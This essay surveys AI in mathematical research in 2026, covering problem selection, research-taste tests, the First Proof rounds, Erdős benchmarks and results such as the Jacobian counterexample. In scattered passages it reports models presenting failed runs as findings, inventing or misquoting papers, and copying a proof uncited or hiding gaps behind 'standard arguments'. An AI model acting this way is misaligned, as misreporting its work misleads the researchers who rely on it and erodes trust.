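Litt gives other examples of duplication. After Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about polynomials, an internal OpenAI model replicated it. Anthropic also replicated many of OpenAI's results. He concludes that the models and the people using them "seem to be solving the same problems". Similarly, after *PatternMiner* was submitted for review, OpenAI superseded one of its results by settling the whole conjecture that the result concerned.

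The people directing the models are a more likely cause of this than weak taste in the models themselves. A company that replicates a rival's result has chosen the problem because the rival solved it. Groups that did work independently may have chosen from much the same lists. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of problems in Lean for testing AI, draws heavily on Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, favours questions whose solutions others can check fairly objectively. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but they steer everyone towards the same sort of problem. Companies also have reason to prefer problems whose solutions will make the news.

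Overlap is also to be expected among groups that choose with good taste or at random, because people seldom hear about the problems AI fails to solve. If several companies' models have similar abilities, and each company tries hundreds of problems, the successes will cluster among problems the models have only just become able to solve. One would therefore expect several proofs of Feige's conjecture soon after models became able to prove it, and three did appear in quick succession. Learning about the models' own taste would require letting models from several companies choose freely from the literature, then comparing their choices, including the problems they failed to solve.

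AI systems already do some of this choosing. Litt notes that one can ask Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pick conjectures, resolve them and check the work, and that people are producing several short papers a day this way. Kambhamettu and colleagues mention a 2026 system by Zheng and others that collects open problems from the literature and ranks them for models to attempt and experts to review. But most research on automated discovery has not focused on choosing problems. According to *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026), several leading systems optimise for constructing explicit objects "rather than high taste problem selection".

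The duplication is wasteful whoever is responsible. Litt reckons that a duplicate proof is worth little more to mathematics than the cost of the computation, plus the information that existing models can solve the problem. Some AI results complete the solution to a problem after deep recent work by other people, and several colleagues have told him that they no longer discuss work in progress for this reason. If they keep quiet, it will become even harder to find out who is working on what.

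### Finding the right lemma

AI systems have had clearer successes in proposing lemmas than in asking other kinds of questions, because a lemma can be tested against the theorem it is meant to help prove. The lemma is useful if it can be proved and makes the theorem easier to prove. A system can therefore try many candidates and discard the failures without knowing what mathematicians find interesting.

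Ju and Dong describe AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for olympiad geometry problems, as a loop between a conventional program and a language model. The program derives everything that follows from the given points and lines, but it can't introduce new ones. If it gets stuck, the language model suggests an extra point and the program continues from there. This repeats until the program reaches the desired conclusion or the attempts run out. Choosing the extra point is traditionally where a human solver needs inspiration, but what feels like inspiration may sometimes be a search through a fairly short list. A later system, HAGeo, also reached gold-medal level without a language model, by following fixed rules for adding midpoints, intersections and reflections.

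In research mathematics the list of possible lemmas is endless, so this approach doesn't carry over directly. The best evidence that AI systems can find useful lemmas in research is indirect. In 2026 they solved major open problems with long proofs, which required finding good intermediate statements. But many of these lemmas may be of no use outside their original proofs. A lemma that other people go on to use is closer to a good conjecture, and finding one takes the same judgement.

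### Judging research outside mathematics

Most direct tests of research taste, meaning the judgement of which work is worth pursuing, come from fields other than mathematics. Results from those tests apply to mathematics only by analogy.

The most careful of these tests concerns research on AI safety. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test keeps only comparisons in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. For the remaining 92 pairs of proposals, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

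The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time in August 2026, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Nearly all the other models were closer to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. These scores are too imprecise to rank the models, but they show no sign that taste improves with general ability.

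The task may have been unfair to the models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how closely each one addressed it. The researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons before discussing them, so the models were graded against preferences formed partly in discussions they couldn't join.

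The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects and analysing data. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round in October, models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. For instance, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

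This is a different weakness from poor choice of questions, and it may matter less in mathematics, because a conjecture needs no experimental design and a failed proof is harder to mistake for a discovery. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found nearly the reverse of Epoch's result in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention an analysis of "experimental research taste" that puts AI above a human expert baseline. These differing results suggest that taste is not a single skill that one test can measure.

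### Who decides what matters

Some mathematicians think that choosing questions will remain a human job however good the models become. Braverman gives the most uncompromising version of this argument. He writes that mathematicians used to be able to value a lemma by whether it helped to solve a notoriously hard problem. Now that machines can solve such problems, he argues, people have to say openly what they find worthwhile and why. He adds that they could reasonably change their minds, just as appraisers could reasonably lower their valuation of gold if someone discovered how to make it.

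His claim would hold even if machines proposed better questions than any mathematician, because he sees people as "the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased", and they would still accept or reject what the machines proposed. Etingof and Gerovitch are more tentative. They expect that mathematicians will still be needed to formulate and prioritise questions, but add that AI may eventually become better at this too. If it does, they appeal to the purpose of the work, which is to expand human knowledge and understanding. Eduardo Sontag imagines the mathematician as a curator who looks through tens of thousands of correct machine-made theorems for the few that matter.

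A machine may be able to learn what people find interesting, since mathematicians' preferences show in what they choose to work on, cite and teach. Litt imagines a successor to the alphabetical machine that has a good sense of what people find interesting and asks many more fundamental questions. He thinks that world would still need mathematicians, but only because the machine's answers wouldn't by themselves give people any understanding. If he is right, the need for curation is a weak argument that mathematicians will still be needed, because a machine that could predict which theorems a curator would keep could do most of the curating.

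I'd be wrong to treat this as refuting Braverman, whose claim is about who has the final say.

A machine can predict people's preferences without having any authority over them. The reply does challenge the belief that people will always come up with the best questions, but whether that challenge succeeds depends on how well models predict those preferences.

So far, AI systems are uneven at asking questions and choosing problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which covers four research areas and more than 90,000 proposals, gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models found the directions that each research community took, but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts who compared the work blind judged the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper to be the weakest of all. So although this way of scoring rewards conformity,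 it was not penalising models for good ideas that nobody else had thought of.

Better training data might close that gap, but what mathematicians value is also changing. Much of the writing a model can learn from dates from a time when proofs of hard theorems were scarce and could make a mathematician's career. Mathematicians have only just begun to value such proofs less, and they don't yet agree on how much less.

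## Answering well-posed questions

An answer to a precisely stated question is either right or wrong. AI systems have advanced furthest at answering such questions. In July 2025 the best systems could solve most of the problems in a competition for school students. By the autumn of 2026 they had settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for eighty years.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42. Vatter notes in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that both solved the first five problems, failed on the very hard sixth, and tied for 27th place with 46 students who had done the same. By January 2026, a newer version of DeepMind's model, Gemini Deep Think, could also solve the sixth problem, according to Feng and colleagues.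 It matched its predecessor on similar problems with about a hundredth of the computation.

Olympiad problems take ingenuity, but their solutions run to a few pages and use school mathematics, whereas a research problem may depend on theorems scattered across decades of papers. AI systems had their first successes with research problems on some of the less famous Erdős problems. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first one that people recognised as solved autonomously by AI, with no earlier solution in print. In the spring, Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of another Erdős problem and got a solution, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). In May, Gowers reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that the model had produced a piece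 of PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him.

### Writing, checking and revising a proof

A single false step invalidates a long proof, so research systems spend much of their effort on checking. In DeepMind's Aletheia, a Generator writes the solution, a Verifier checks it, and a Reviser corrects it. All three run on the same underlying model.

Feng and colleagues found that a model can often catch its own mistakes if it reads the finished solution separately from the long reasoning that produced it. They suggest two explanations. Training may reward a model for bluffing, since a guess sometimes earns credit. Or the reasoning may mislead the model, because many pages leading towards a false conclusion look like evidence for it.

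Aletheia also returns no answer if the Verifier never approves one, which wastes much less of a mathematician's time than a wrong proof that takes a day to read. On a private DeepMind test of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, but over 82% of those answers were correct. On 30 hard olympiad-style problems, it scored 95.1%, while the version of Deep Think that had won gold six months earlier scored 65.7%.

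The system can also search the web. Access alone wasn't enough to stop the model from inventing papers. After extensive training in using search, it mostly stopped, but misquoted real papers instead, which is a subtler mistake. Letting it run Python code made little difference, presumably because it already calculated well.

### Ten unpublished lemmas

*First Proof* tested such systems on ordinary research questions. On 5 February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues published ten questions they had already answered and kept their answers encrypted until 13 February. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger papers, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. No answer had appeared online or in a talk, so no system could look one up. Problem 4, for instance, concerns a quantity that becomes large when some of a polynomial's roots are close together. It asks whether this quantity always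 satisfies a certain inequality when two polynomials are combined in a particular way.

Anyone could take part in FirstProof, and systems could use the internet, but they had to produce their proofs autonomously. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) quotes the rule that a system "should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content". People also could not help a system isolate the core of a problem.

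The DeepMind team ran two versions of Aletheia, pasted in the questions unchanged and did not intervene until the runs ended. Both versions returned solutions to Problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and nothing for the other four. For each problem solved, the team chose the solution it judged better, and it consulted experts, some of whom worked partly for Google. The experts unanimously accepted five of the six. On Problem 8, five of seven experts accepted the proof and the other two thought it left out too much detail, though nobody claimed to have found an error.

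Each version on its own got at least one problem wrong. One answer to Problem 7 relied on the claim that if a symmetry of order two moves every point of a space, then the space's Euler characteristic, a number that partly describes its shape, must be even. This is true for spaces built from finitely many pieces but not in general. Aletheia's Verifier approved the argument, and a separate final check led only to a request for repairs, so checking can miss a fatal error even though it helps a great deal.

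OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems by a model that was still in training. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the attempts at Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as having a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also believed its proof for Problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the official comments and other people's analysis. Several attempts were still under review. Readers therefore had to work out which of the ten proofs to trust, whereas Aletheia gave no answer to the four problems it failed to solve.

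Together, the two systems appear to have solved eight of the ten problems, all but 1 and 3. The total falls to seven without the disputed Problem 8, and to six if OpenAI's proof of Problem 4 or 6 also turns out to be wrong, so six to eight is a reasonable estimate.

People disagreed about how autonomously OpenAI's model had produced its answers. OpenAI's researchers had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* called this rule-breaking, and OpenAI conceded that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation would require.

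The rule was less clear than this suggests. Feng and colleagues think it could be acceptable to ask a system to clarify a technical point, as a referee might ask an author, if the full transcript is public and contains no mathematical ideas from people. But they add that only an expert would know which point to ask about. They also think the rules allow people to choose among many attempts, though this can improve the results enormously. Telling a model which of its earlier strategies was worth retrying seems harder to defend, because recognising a promising approach is a large part of solving a research problem.

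### Two stricter rounds

The organisers settled this dispute in the second round, in June 2026, by running every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with proofs of up to eight pages. Four systems each had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. The organisers had first tried the problems on several public models, and none solved any within half an hour.

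Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone having to check the correction. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. ProofCouncil, a scaffold built by a team mostly from ETH Zurich, did best, solving six problems by Nature's count and seven by the organisers' later count. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working without a scaffold, solved five.

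Problem 2 shows how a system can solve a new problem by reusing an existing proof. A Möbius band is made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, settling a question open for almost fifty years. For *First Proof* he posed a version in which the band consists of triangles that may stretch and shrink slightly, so that nobody could apply his theorem directly. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

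Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two of them did not cite his paper, although one of those two followed it line by line in places and kept his labels. Referees would treat this as plagiarism in a human author. The adaptation did take real mathematical work, but Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could do it fairly quickly.

Other results are harder to explain by borrowing. Problem 5 asks whether a randomly fluctuating string that gets a push wherever it crosses zero can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The three mathematicians who contributed it spent four or five weeks on their proof. One system found a correct proof by a different route, and the referees were impressed. But the time a person needs is evidently a poor guide to how hard a problem is for AI. No system made substantial progress on Problem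 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes that do not increase area, although Larry Guth had probably solved it in about two weeks of part-time work.

The referees also noticed that AI solutions often worked through the routine steps in great detail and then skipped the hardest one. A typical solution might attribute a key claim to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain it.

The third round, in October, allowed proofs of up to twelve pages and gave wrong solutions negative marks, so they scored worse than no submission. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and that GPT-6 Astra, without a scaffold, solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three and declined to submit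 five others. Humanize, the only entry built on a model that anyone can download, solved none. Its model, Kimi K3, had come out that summer, but referees found it generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025.

| Round | Longest proof | Best system | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 5 pages | Aletheia, 6 (one disputed) | probably 6 to 8 |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | ProofCouncil, 6 or 7 | 7 |
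| October 2026 | 12 pages | ProofCouncil, 9 | 10 |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling results from the second and third rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. With only ten problems per round, OpenAI's rise from five to seven could also be luck. Cost fell more clearly, from $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten attempts in June to $36 for GPT-6 Astra's in October.

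Scaffolds had mixed effects. ProofCouncil, which used GPT-6 Astra along with other companies' models, cost $1,888 and solved two more problems than Astra did alone. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), MerLean was also built on GPT-6 Astra but solved only four. One run on ten problems is too little evidence to rank the scaffolds, but it shows that an elaborate scaffold does not guarantee a better result.

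### Questions with a single right answer

*First Proof* needed thirty referees to grade a few dozen proofs. Grading takes less work when the answer is a number or formula that a program can compare with the correct one, so tests of this kind can include many more questions and repeated runs.

In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 well-posed questions, most of them at or around a workshop in Leipzig. Each question had to build on published research and have a unique answer that was hard to guess (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026, *Benchmarks in Leipzig*). The questions were also chosen to be hard for the models of that time. Five leading models tried each one before its author could submit it, and it qualified only if at most three got it right.

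In those first attempts, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 44 questions. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 91. Part of this gain came from tools, because only the later models could search the web and run code. A fairer comparison is with GPT-5.5 Pro, which had both tools around the start of June. It was right in 79% of its attempts, which makes the gain over the summer 12 percentage points.

Repeated attempts also helped. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 13 questions in a single attempt but 44 when it had 20 attempts at each. In September there were four questions that no model solved, yet weaker models had already solved two of them in May, when each had 20 attempts. By the end, only one of the 100 questions remained unsolved. Stump and colleagues conclude that questions written like exercises on published research are no longer very informative about the best models.

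FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of several hundred problems, also asks for short answers. Specialists typically need hours or days for each problem. Leading models solved under 2% when Epoch introduced it in November 2024, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported about 40% for GPT-5.2 on the three easier of its four tiers. But these older scores are unreliable. In 2026 Epoch used an AI-assisted review to check 350 problems for errors, and by June it had revised 135 of them and removed 12. Some answers that Epoch had marked wrong may well have been right. In Leipzig, too, problem authors corrected four answers during the later rounds, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

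OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions, which makes its own models' scores harder to interpret. Neither test requires a proof, so a model can get full marks for a correct formula reached by a bad argument. The tests also contain no open problems, since the problem writers must know the answers. *First Proof* does require proofs, but only of results that a mathematician has already proved in a few pages. With an open problem, no one knows whether a short proof exists, or even whether the statement is true.

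### Unit distances

In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A fine square grid gives many unit distances. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance exactly 1, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√325 it has 24, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways (1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15²). With a well-chosen spacing as n grows, the number of unit distances eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n. The improvement is slow, though, and for large n the total stays below n^1.01, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

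The model disproved Erdős's conjecture by finding arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, for some fixed positive number δ. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. Few specialists in this kind of geometry know that subject well, and most people who worked on the problem had been trying to prove the conjecture.

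People seem to have contributed mainly by explaining and assessing the result. OpenAI published a companion paper in which Gowers, Noga Alon, Will Sawin, Litt and others commented on the proof, and the model's recorded reasoning shows how it reached the proof.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps given by polynomials. For example, one polynomial map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and another undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). Near any point, a map stretches or squeezes space by some factor, which is calculated from a determinant of derivatives called the Jacobian. For the first map, this factor is 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that, in any number of dimensions, if a polynomial map's factor is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it.

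By early August 2026, Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the conjecture in three dimensions. The counterexample also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, since one can add variables and leave them unchanged, but it does not settle the two-dimensional case.

A counterexample of this kind is far easier to check than to find. A polynomial map on the complex numbers that never sends two different points to the same place always has a polynomial inverse, so every counterexample must send some pair of different points to the same place. Given the formula and such a pair, a computer algebra program can quickly check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and substituting the two points.

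Litt credits the discovery to the model. OpenAI's later replication is weaker evidence of ability, because the second team knew that a counterexample existed, unlike the mathematicians who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture.

### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten problems chosen by people. According to Quartz (2026), each problem had been open for at least ten years, and OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and complete Lean proofs of all ten results. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, reports that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computation, but notes that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without success.

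One of the ten results was the first example of a group that is not sofic. Roughly, a group is sofic if one can imitate any finite part of it, as closely as one likes, by shuffling a finite set of objects. Mathematicians had proved several theorems for all sofic groups without knowing whether every group was sofic. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, calls this question one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory, judging by talks he had attended. He doubts that many experts firmly believed every group was sofic, so he regards the new group more as an example people had long been looking for than as a refutation.

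Another result concerns a problem on multicolour Ramsey numbers that Gowers had worked on long ago and had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime.

### Covering pairs with triangle-free graphs

The Ramsey problem is easiest to understand in the version Gowers worked on. A graph is triangle-free if no three of its points are all joined to one another. Given k triangle-free graphs on the same set of points, with every pair of points joined in at least one of the graphs, the problem is to find the largest possible number of points.

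With one graph the answer is two, since joining every pair among three points makes a triangle. For larger k, a simple method is to label each point with a different string of k binary digits. The first graph joins two points if their first digits differ, the second graph joins them if their second digits differ, and so on. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so every pair of points is joined in at least one graph. None of the graphs contains a triangle, because among any three points at least two have the same digit in a given position. Such graphs, whose points fall into two groups with no connections inside either, are called bipartite. There are 2^k labels, so the method covers 2^k points.

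A better construction starts with five points arranged in a circle. One graph joins each point to its two neighbours, and another joins each point to the two points that are not its neighbours. Each graph is a 5-cycle, a single loop through all five points, so it contains no triangle. Together, the two graphs join every pair of the five points, whereas two bipartite graphs can do this for at most four points.

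This extends to more points by labelling each point with a different string of digits from 0 to 4 and using two graphs for each position. One graph joins points whose digits in that position are neighbours on the circle, and the other joins points whose digits are different but not neighbours. For even k, k graphs allow strings of k/2 digits, so the method covers 5^(k/2) points. For k = 8, this gives 5⁴ = 625 points, compared with 2⁸ = 256 for bipartite graphs.

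The growth is still exponential. Each additional bipartite graph doubles the number of points, and each additional 5-cycle graph multiplies it by √5, or about 2.24, on average. A better starting pattern would give a larger multiplier, but repeating any one pattern in this way keeps the multiplier fixed. The open question was whether another method could make the average multiplier grow without limit as k increases.

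OpenAI's model proved that the number of points k triangle-free graphs can cover grows superexponentially in k, which means that it eventually overtakes 10^k, 1000^k and every other fixed number raised to the power k. The multicolour Ramsey number R(3, 3, …, 3), with k threes, is the smallest number of points that k triangle-free graphs cannot cover, so it grows superexponentially too.

Superexponential growth requires triangle-free graphs whose points need more and more colours as k increases, where joined points must have different colours. To see why, suppose r colours are enough for each graph. For a bipartite graph r is 2, and for a 5-cycle it is 3. Each point then has a list of k colours, one from each graph. Every pair of points is joined in at least one graph, so no two points can have the same list. There are only r^k possible lists, so if r is fixed, the number of points can grow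 only exponentially. Mathematicians had known for decades how to build triangle-free graphs that need many colours, but they did not know whether k of them could together join every pair among superexponentially many points.

The model found the kind of construction that Gowers had looked for and weakly expected to exist, though many others believed that the growth was only exponential. Proving that the construction works for arbitrarily large k takes a general argument, so the model did more than check examples until one worked.

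### From ten problems to hundreds

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company classed 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved around 6% and made some progress on about 9%.

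This answers for October the question Willison raised in August. The rate is remarkable for open problems that OpenAI considered major, although well over 90% of the attempts failed to produce a complete solution. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost per result at $100 to $1,000. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model also proved many general statements.

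### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The autumn's results also overturned an assumption on which much of theoretical computer science relied. The 3-SAT problem gives n statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each involving at most three of the statements. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. The obvious method is to try all 2^n choices, which is impractical even for n = 100.

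Faster methods reduce this to about 1.31^n steps, which is still exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method must take exponential time, so improvements could never bring the base arbitrarily close to 1. Researchers had used this assumption to argue that many other problems have no fast solution either.

On 26 October OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that it came with a proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and stated that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. A 2^o(n) time algorithm takes fewer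 than c^n steps for any fixed c above 1, such as 1.0001, once n is large enough.

The many hardness results that assumed the hypothesis no longer have support, though some may still be true. P versus NP remains open, because a running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still faster than every fixed power of n. The new method may not speed up practical software, since its advantage may appear only for enormous n.

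Earlier in October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, a similar assumption about much easier problems, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026). An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

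## Which questions AI answers rarely, and how answers are checked

Companies rarely announce failures, so an announced solution shows that an AI system can solve one problem but gives little idea of how often it would solve similar ones. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Tao made this complaint in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He added that announcements often leave out what the attempts cost, how much people helped and how much of the solution was already in print. Finding out which questions AI rarely answers requires counting both successes and failures across whole lists of problems.

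### Success rates on whole lists

In early 2026, AI systems solved only one or two per cent of the Erdős problems that people tried them on, mostly the easier ones, according to a database of attempts described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Some of those successes were doubtful. Problem 397, for example, had been an exercise in the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an agent that tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in a public Lean collection. It settled nine, but several were parts or variants of a problem, and it unambiguously resolved only four whole problems.

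Aletheia's 13 correct answers on 700 problems also come to about 2%. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading that figure as a success rate, because some of the 13 were old solutions found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

Published papers are almost no use for estimating how often AI succeeds, because people tend to write a paper when something has worked. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) looked at papers that made substantial use of AI and found 717 records of named open problems, of which it labels 510, or 71%, as fully resolved.

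Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, designed a fairer test. From 652 open problems, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that seemed the most interesting and difficult, and whose solution, if a person had produced it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture to prove or disprove it in Lean with no human help. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures. The other four models, two older ones from OpenAI and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, settled none.

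Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931, probably the oldest Erdős problem still open, but spent $405 on it, so the result didn't count. The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. The sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that no fixed fraction works.

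Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across these and the original run, Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly bipartite graphs (Problem 74) | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| Prime factors of sums (Problem 126) | proved | 4 of 4 |
| Distinct sums (Problem 1) | disproved | 2 of 4 |
| Trees inside graphs (Problem 548) | proved | 1 of 3 |
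| Exponents for bipartite graphs (Problem 571) | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | still open | 0 of 172 |

Astra's successes were concentrated on certain conjectures. It settled two every time it tried and failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others, so a few more attempts at similar prices probably wouldn't have settled most of those. The first run cost about $10,000 per solution, which is cheap for an important open problem, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000. The scores may well understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model got no credit for a correct argument it couldn't write in Lean.

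They also went out of date quickly. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page. Many of the solutions came at once, with OpenAI's October release. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark began.

The success rate also depends on which problems are on the list. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried for the October release, and made partial progress on others. Leech and colleagues contrast the overall rate with a 45% rate for an earlier OpenAI announcement. A gap that large probably has more to do with which problems the company chose, and how much computing it used on each, than with any change in the model.

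### Many problems or one

A 6% success rate is excellent for someone who doesn't mind which problems get solved, since 4,000 attempts yield more than 200 solutions. Litt compares this way of working to playing a slot machine, and fears it will become the best strategy for a mathematical career as long as universities reward papers. But at the same rate, a mathematician who needs the answer to one particular question has a 94% chance of getting no complete solution, and trying again helps only if the first attempt failed by chance.

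Human mathematicians often spend years on a single problem, and much of that time goes into working out what to ask. Litt, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes his own research as "trying to identify the most basic situation in which our understanding fails", and he treats solving problems as secondary. He also finds that crucial lemmas are often much harder to discover than to prove.

Companies can also concentrate on one problem if they are willing to pay for it. The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids flow, is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved it with 10,000 agents in 88 hours and spent millions of dollars on computing. Most of the October results came from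 a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The contrast between broad AI work and deep human work is therefore partly a matter of budget, though few mathematicians could pay for a search as large as OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes.

Pixton, who had ordinary access to the models, thought in August that LLMs were speeding up his research by no more than about 15%, and that the publicised successes obscured how rarely models solve problems that there is reason to believe are hard. He once asked a model to prove a statement using an approach he suggested. The first of the proof's four steps contained a small observation he had missed, but each of the other three relied on a plausible lemma with a sketchy or incorrect justification. He spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to repair them,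 then replaced all three with a better argument of his own. He concluded that he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

### Gowers on examples and search

In August 2026, Gowers tried to work out what the problems that LLMs solve have in common. He noticed that nearly all the most famous ones had been settled by an example or a counterexample, including unit distances, the Jacobian conjecture, the non-sofic group and the Ramsey problem. But he found it surprisingly hard to say what a counterexample is, which makes it harder to conclude that LLMs are especially good at finding them.

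The obvious definition of a counterexample, an object that lacks a property all objects of its kind were supposed to have, is too broad because it also covers results that mathematicians would call theorems. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. If this were false, every number N would have a larger odd number that isn't such a sum. Vinogradov found an N for which that fails, so he found a counterexample under this definition.

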